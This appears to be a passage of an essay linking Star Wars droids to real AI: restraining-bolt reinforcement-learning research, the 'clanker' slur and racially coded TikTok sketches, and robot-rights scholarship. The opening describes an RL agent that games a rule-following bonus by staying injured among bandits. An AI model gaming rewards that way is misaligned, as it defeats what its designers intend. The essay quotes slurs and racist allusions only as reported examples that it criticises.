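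Cutting the wood would bring the merchant 50 points at once and 100 more six steps later. Those later points are worth about 53 at the time of cutting, so the bonus must be above 103 to make the merchant leave the tree alone. But the merchant can also stand among the bandits and fail to escape for fifteen rounds, instead of reaching the market in ten. It cuts no wood there, so it collects the bonus for five extra rounds and loses only 50 points at the end for its injuries. The bonus must be below 60 to make the trip to market more attractive. No bonus meets both conditions, so the merchant either breaks the rule by cutting wood or stays among the bandits and gets injured to collect the bonus.

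The Vienna group solved the problem by changing the bolt so that it gives no reward for obedience and deducts points for each violation, which leaves nothing to gain by waiting. This also lets them add a second rule for what to do once the first has been broken. Their "pacifist" merchant loses 5 points for entering bandit country and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when attacked there. It enters one dangerous area and surrenders its goods because the map offers no other route, but goes around the next one when it has a choice, even though the dangerous route has more to gather.

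Choosing the penalties took trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) introduced a method in which the designer ranks the rules by importance and an algorithm computes the smallest penalties that will enforce that ranking. In one test, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, less importantly, avoid danger. It circled near its home until time ran out when given only the second rule, but with both rules it crossed the one dangerous area it couldn't avoid and went around the other. The computation for these two rules took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. The paper won an award at a leading AI conference.

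A learning program based on neural networks can handle larger worlds, so *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) moved to Pac-Man. The player eats pellets in a maze and can sometimes eat the ghosts too, for 200 points each. The paper's "vegan" rule forbids eating ghosts. Without a bolt, one program averaged 3.7 ghosts and 1,490 points a game and won 84 per cent of its games. With the bolt, it ate fewer than one ghost per hundred games and won 93 per cent, but averaged only 869 points because it gave up the points for ghosts.

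They then added a more important rule that contradicts the first and requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. The better of two standard learning algorithms broke this rule in fewer than 4 per cent of games and ate about one ghost per game, close to the minimum the new rule required. The other algorithm broke it in about 41 per cent of games and won only 18 per cent.

The researchers also gave up strict ranking of the rules. They point out that if avoiding collisions came before everything else, a self-driving car should never leave the garage. Instead, they let a large improvement on a minor rule outweigh a slight lapse on a major one. They still assume that the bolt receives reliable information about what is happening, which is easy to provide in Pac-Man and hard on a street. With wrong information, the bolt would penalize the agent for violations it hadn't committed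 and miss real ones. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026), a diploma thesis at the same university, continues the work.

### A bolt that works before there is a will

The fictional bolt holds back or overrides a will that formed without it, as R2-D2's and ND-5's did, whereas the software bolt shapes the agent's policy during training. A robot that has learned to bring each guest one drink and one snack isn't straining to bring a second drink, because the bonus for following the rule counted toward its score just as the points for deliveries did, and its policy is the result of both. Removing the bolt afterwards wouldn't release an earlier robot, although the robot would lose the messages about what stage it had reached. The method is more like Kuiil's retraining of IG-11, or the design of Petersen's robot that finds laundry rewarding from the start, than the Jawas' practice of fitting droids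 with bolts.

The 2025 version comes a little closer to the film. It learns a separate estimate for each rule, so its designers can switch a rule off and on again without retraining the agent. In one test, a permission to cut wood took effect after fifteen steps, and the merchant passed the first tree but cut the second. A supervisor that checks each action just before the agent takes it and replaces forbidden ones would be closer still. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and two colleagues published such a system for Pac-Man in 2022, but the name "restraining bolt" refers to the method that changes what an agent learns to prefer.

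None of this wrongs the agents if a program that plays Pac-Man has no feelings, as nearly everyone would suppose. The Vienna papers use the name as a convenient label. A footnote in one accurately describes the restraining bolt as a device "used to enforce obedience in droids", but doesn't mention how the droids feel about it.

### How "clanker" left the Clone Wars

"Clanker" is older than *Star Wars*. The science-fiction writer William Tenn used it in a 1958 article for the robots of films such as *Metropolis*. It entered the franchise in 2005 with *Republic Commando*, a video game about a squad of clone soldiers led by the player, and *The Clone Wars* made it familiar. The clones who use the insult against droid soldiers are themselves manufactured to fight.

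In the summer of 2025 people began to use "clanker" widely for delivery robots, chatbots and automated telephone agents. Kaak (2025), in *Robophobia is all too human*, reports that Adam Aleksic, a linguist popular online, explained this by saying people felt they needed a slur for AI. Other science fiction already contained such slurs, including "skinjob" from *Blade Runner* and "toaster" from *Battlestar Galactica*. But "skinjob" suits only machines that look human, and "toaster" is already the name of a kitchen appliance. A listener can guess what "clanker" means without having seen *Star Wars*.

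The word soon reached politics when Ruben Gallego, a United States senator, used it to promote a bill that would require call centres to tell callers when they were speaking to a machine and to offer them a person. He said the bill meant that nobody would "have to talk to a clanker" if they didn't want to. George Lucas had predicted discrimination against robots a year earlier, but Gallego was objecting to how companies use machines, which is not why the bartender in Star Wars turns away C-3PO.

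### The robot boyfriend

Comedians used the word differently, in sketches about a future with robots. In July 2025 Harrison Stewart, a 19-year-old who performs as Chaise, received an email advertising the "perfect" AI girlfriend and responded with a TikTok sketch. He plays a father in 2044 who meets his daughter's robot boyfriend and insists on calling him by his model number instead of his name, according to AI News' *The AI Slur 'Clanker' Has Become a Cover for Racist TikTok Skits* (2025). A sketch with the same plot by the TikTok user @vibestealer had more than 7.7 million views by early August, according to Michigan Public (2025). That father asks about the boyfriend's intentions while coughing "clanker" and "garbage" into his fist. In another popular format, people apologise to their future robot overlords for their anti-robot past.

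The humour depends on the audience recognising an old kind of bigot, the man who rejects a suitor because of what the suitor is and calls him by a number. It is absurd to see such a man worked up about a machine. His refusal to use the boyfriend's name also recalls Fives's complaint in *The Clone Wars* that he isn't just a number, with the sympathies reversed.

Later sketches copied real racism more closely. Daily Dot describes performers with heavy Southern accents who refuse to serve robots in restaurants, or dress as policemen and remove "clankers" from buses. Some mention "Rosa Sparks", after Rosa Parks, who was arrested in 1955 for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Know Your Meme lists a sketch with the insult "wireback", which adapts a slur against Mexicans. In another, which had 800,000 views, a policeman from 2050 calls a robot "George Droyd", an allusion to George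 Floyd, a black man whom a police officer murdered in Minneapolis in 2020.

The bartender in the 1977 film turned droids away in much the same way, but he was a passing detail in Luke's story, while the sketches focus entirely on the bigot.

### Whether the joke is racist

Salon's *Is "clanker" a slur?* (2025) reported that by August some social media users considered the jokes thinly veiled racism. On 2 September an X user summarised the genre as white people opposed to AI asking, "what if we treated robots… like they're black". Kaak complains that most of the videos barely concern AI and instead re-enact the oppression of the Jim Crow era, the decades of legal segregation in the American South. He also cites Aleksic's view that "clanker" spread partly because it resembles the most notorious slur against black Americans.

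Student Life's *Clanker* (2025), an opinion piece in a university newspaper, puts the objection most sharply: "These scenarios don't parody racism; they perform it." On this view, the audience enjoys hearing slurs and uses the robot as an excuse.

Stewart, who is black, also came to have doubts. His fans called him "the clanker guy", and his videos had millions of views. In August he announced that he would stop making them because of the joke and how people were responding to it. *All in the Family* had faced the same problem with Archie Bunker, a bigoted character whose creators couldn't control who laughed at him or why.

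People who defend the sketches give several replies that don't fit together well. Some viewers quoted by Daily Dot see the echo of segregation as a deliberate, self-aware part of the joke. If so, the sketches are mocking racists, and the robot has to stand for someone the bigot is wrong about. Others say that nothing aimed at a machine can be racist. But if the robot is only a machine, the father in Stewart's sketch is right about it, though rude, and the sketch no longer shows what is wrong with people like him.

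A narrower version of the second reply concerns only the word. The news site Axios, drawing on the work of the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg, argued that "clanker" is derogatory but not a slur, because it doesn't help to keep any group of people down. This is a reasonable point about the word, but it doesn't address the objection because it considers only the robots. The objectors are worried about black viewers who hear a routine built on their own history.

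The most serious reply is that the hostility is aimed at the technology and the companies behind it, and that there are many reasons for it. In a 2026 survey by Elon University, 83 per cent of American adults expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. Delivery robots get in the way of pedestrians, and AI companies have trained their products on other people's work without asking. Gallego's use of the word fits this defence, since he had a particular business practice in mind. A sketch about a robot on a bus doesn't, because it involves no company and no lost jobs. Stewart's first video falls between the two, as it began with a company trying to sell him a girlfriend.

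The human-robot interaction researchers Rosén, Tran and Geiskkovitch found a similar mixture in online "robophobia". In *Clankers in the Cultural Imagination*, they report that fear of people having romances with robots is a common theme, along with words such as "clanker" that verbally "dehumanize" the machines. "Dehumanize" fits the sketches well, even though robots were never human, because the performers first give the robot a name, a girlfriend or a seat on the bus, and then take that away.

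### The word in late 2026

By the spring of 2026, both Merriam-Webster and Collins had entries for "clanker", and the word was still in the headlines that autumn. On 8 October, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced that from 12 November it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. The company said the ban was for extreme cases and didn't cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Dellinger (2026) reported this with some amusement in *Anthropic Moves Us One Step Closer to Making 'Clanker' a Slur*. The joke in the headline depends on the idea that a word becomes a slur only when it can wrong somebody.

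*Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans* (Novak, 2026) describes how the ban started an online argument about whether machines have feelings. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, said he didn't think language models were conscious but the rule was probably a good idea. That position is consistent. Kant similarly opposed cruelty to dogs without believing that we owe them anything. Musk went further and said, "Cruelty to something that believes it is experiencing pain is not ok". Novak contrasts this concern for robots with what Novak sees as the harm Musk did to Americans by cutting the federal government in 2025.

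Musk's unusual test is whether the machine believes it is in pain, not whether it is in pain. People who believe they are in pain are rarely wrong, but a chatbot can produce the sentence "this hurts" because it has read millions of similar sentences. Establishing whether it believes what it has written is about as hard as establishing whether it feels anything. C-3PO would pass easily if viewers take his complaints at face value. If, as Lucas holds, droids only act as if they were human, C-3PO would presumably fail, because he would only be acting as if he believed he was in pain.

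### Star Wars in the study of robot rights

Scholars of robot rights have taken less from *Star Wars* than engineers and comedians have. For *The History of AI Rights Research*, Jamie Harris of the Sentience Institute searched 270 academic works on the moral standing of artificial beings. Asimov's name appeared in 71 of them, *Frankenstein* in 30, *Star Trek* in 23 and *R.U.R.* in 19. *Star Wars* appeared in 16, slightly fewer than *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*.

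These are keyword counts that Harris didn't check by hand, and a mention in a footnote counts as much as a whole chapter, so the gap of seven works between *Star Trek* and *Star Wars* means little. Harris also separates works that raise the question of what people owe to robots, such as *R.U.R.*, from works that scholars mostly use as passing examples, and puts both *Star Trek* and *Star Wars* in the second group. This is a little unfair to *Star Trek*, because it devoted a 1989 episode to a hearing on whether the android Data was property, while the *Star Wars* films have no such hearing for philosophers to cite.

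The academic debate also began without them. Harris traces it to a 1960 conference volume in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote about the contradictions of slavery as a source of useful labour. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but a more intelligent slave will insist more on doing things his own way. R2-D2 behaves this way with his owners in the Star Wars films, the first of which came out seventeen years later. Wiener set cruelty aside because he didn't think anyone would feel responsible for a machine's welfare.

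In the same volume, the philosopher Michael Scriven imagined societies for the prevention of cruelty to robots. He proposed teaching a robot English, making it unable to lie, and asking it whether it was a person. The first robot to answer yes would qualify as one. L3-37 would say yes, but R2-D2 would have trouble meeting the condition about lying. Four years later, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam warned that the "civil rights of robots" could become a practical problem sooner than people expected. Philosophers had been discussing robot rights for more than half a century when L3-37 asked Lando for equal rights in 2018.

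The films may have had more effect on the public than on philosophers. In *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome* (2016), S. Shyam Sundar, T. Franklin Waddell and Eun Hwa Jung surveyed 379 older Americans about the robots they remembered from films. Those who recalled more robots were less anxious about real ones, and those who recalled a robot they had sympathised with tended to have a better opinion of real ones. A survey like this can't show that the films caused the difference, because people who are comfortable with robots may watch more films about them and remember them better. It also doesn't isolate *Star Wars*, whose audiences could as easily remember a battle droid as R2-D2.

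Engineers have begun to use fiction to test real machines. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to recall the decisions that robots and AIs face in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and turn them into more than 9,000 questions with good and bad answers. On a small set that people had also judged, a current model chose acceptable actions 79.4 per cent of the time, and 95.8 per cent when given written principles to follow. The fictional machines did so 21.2 per cent of the time. Their low score reflects the needs of drama more than the behaviour of machines, because a story needs somebody to make a bad decision.

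They also had the model draft rules of conduct from the stories. One rule, drawn from *R.U.R.*, reads, "I shall not initiate violent actions against humans unless in immediate self-defense." Sermanet and colleagues cite it as a sign that science fiction biases such rules towards conflict, and they built a procedure for amending them.
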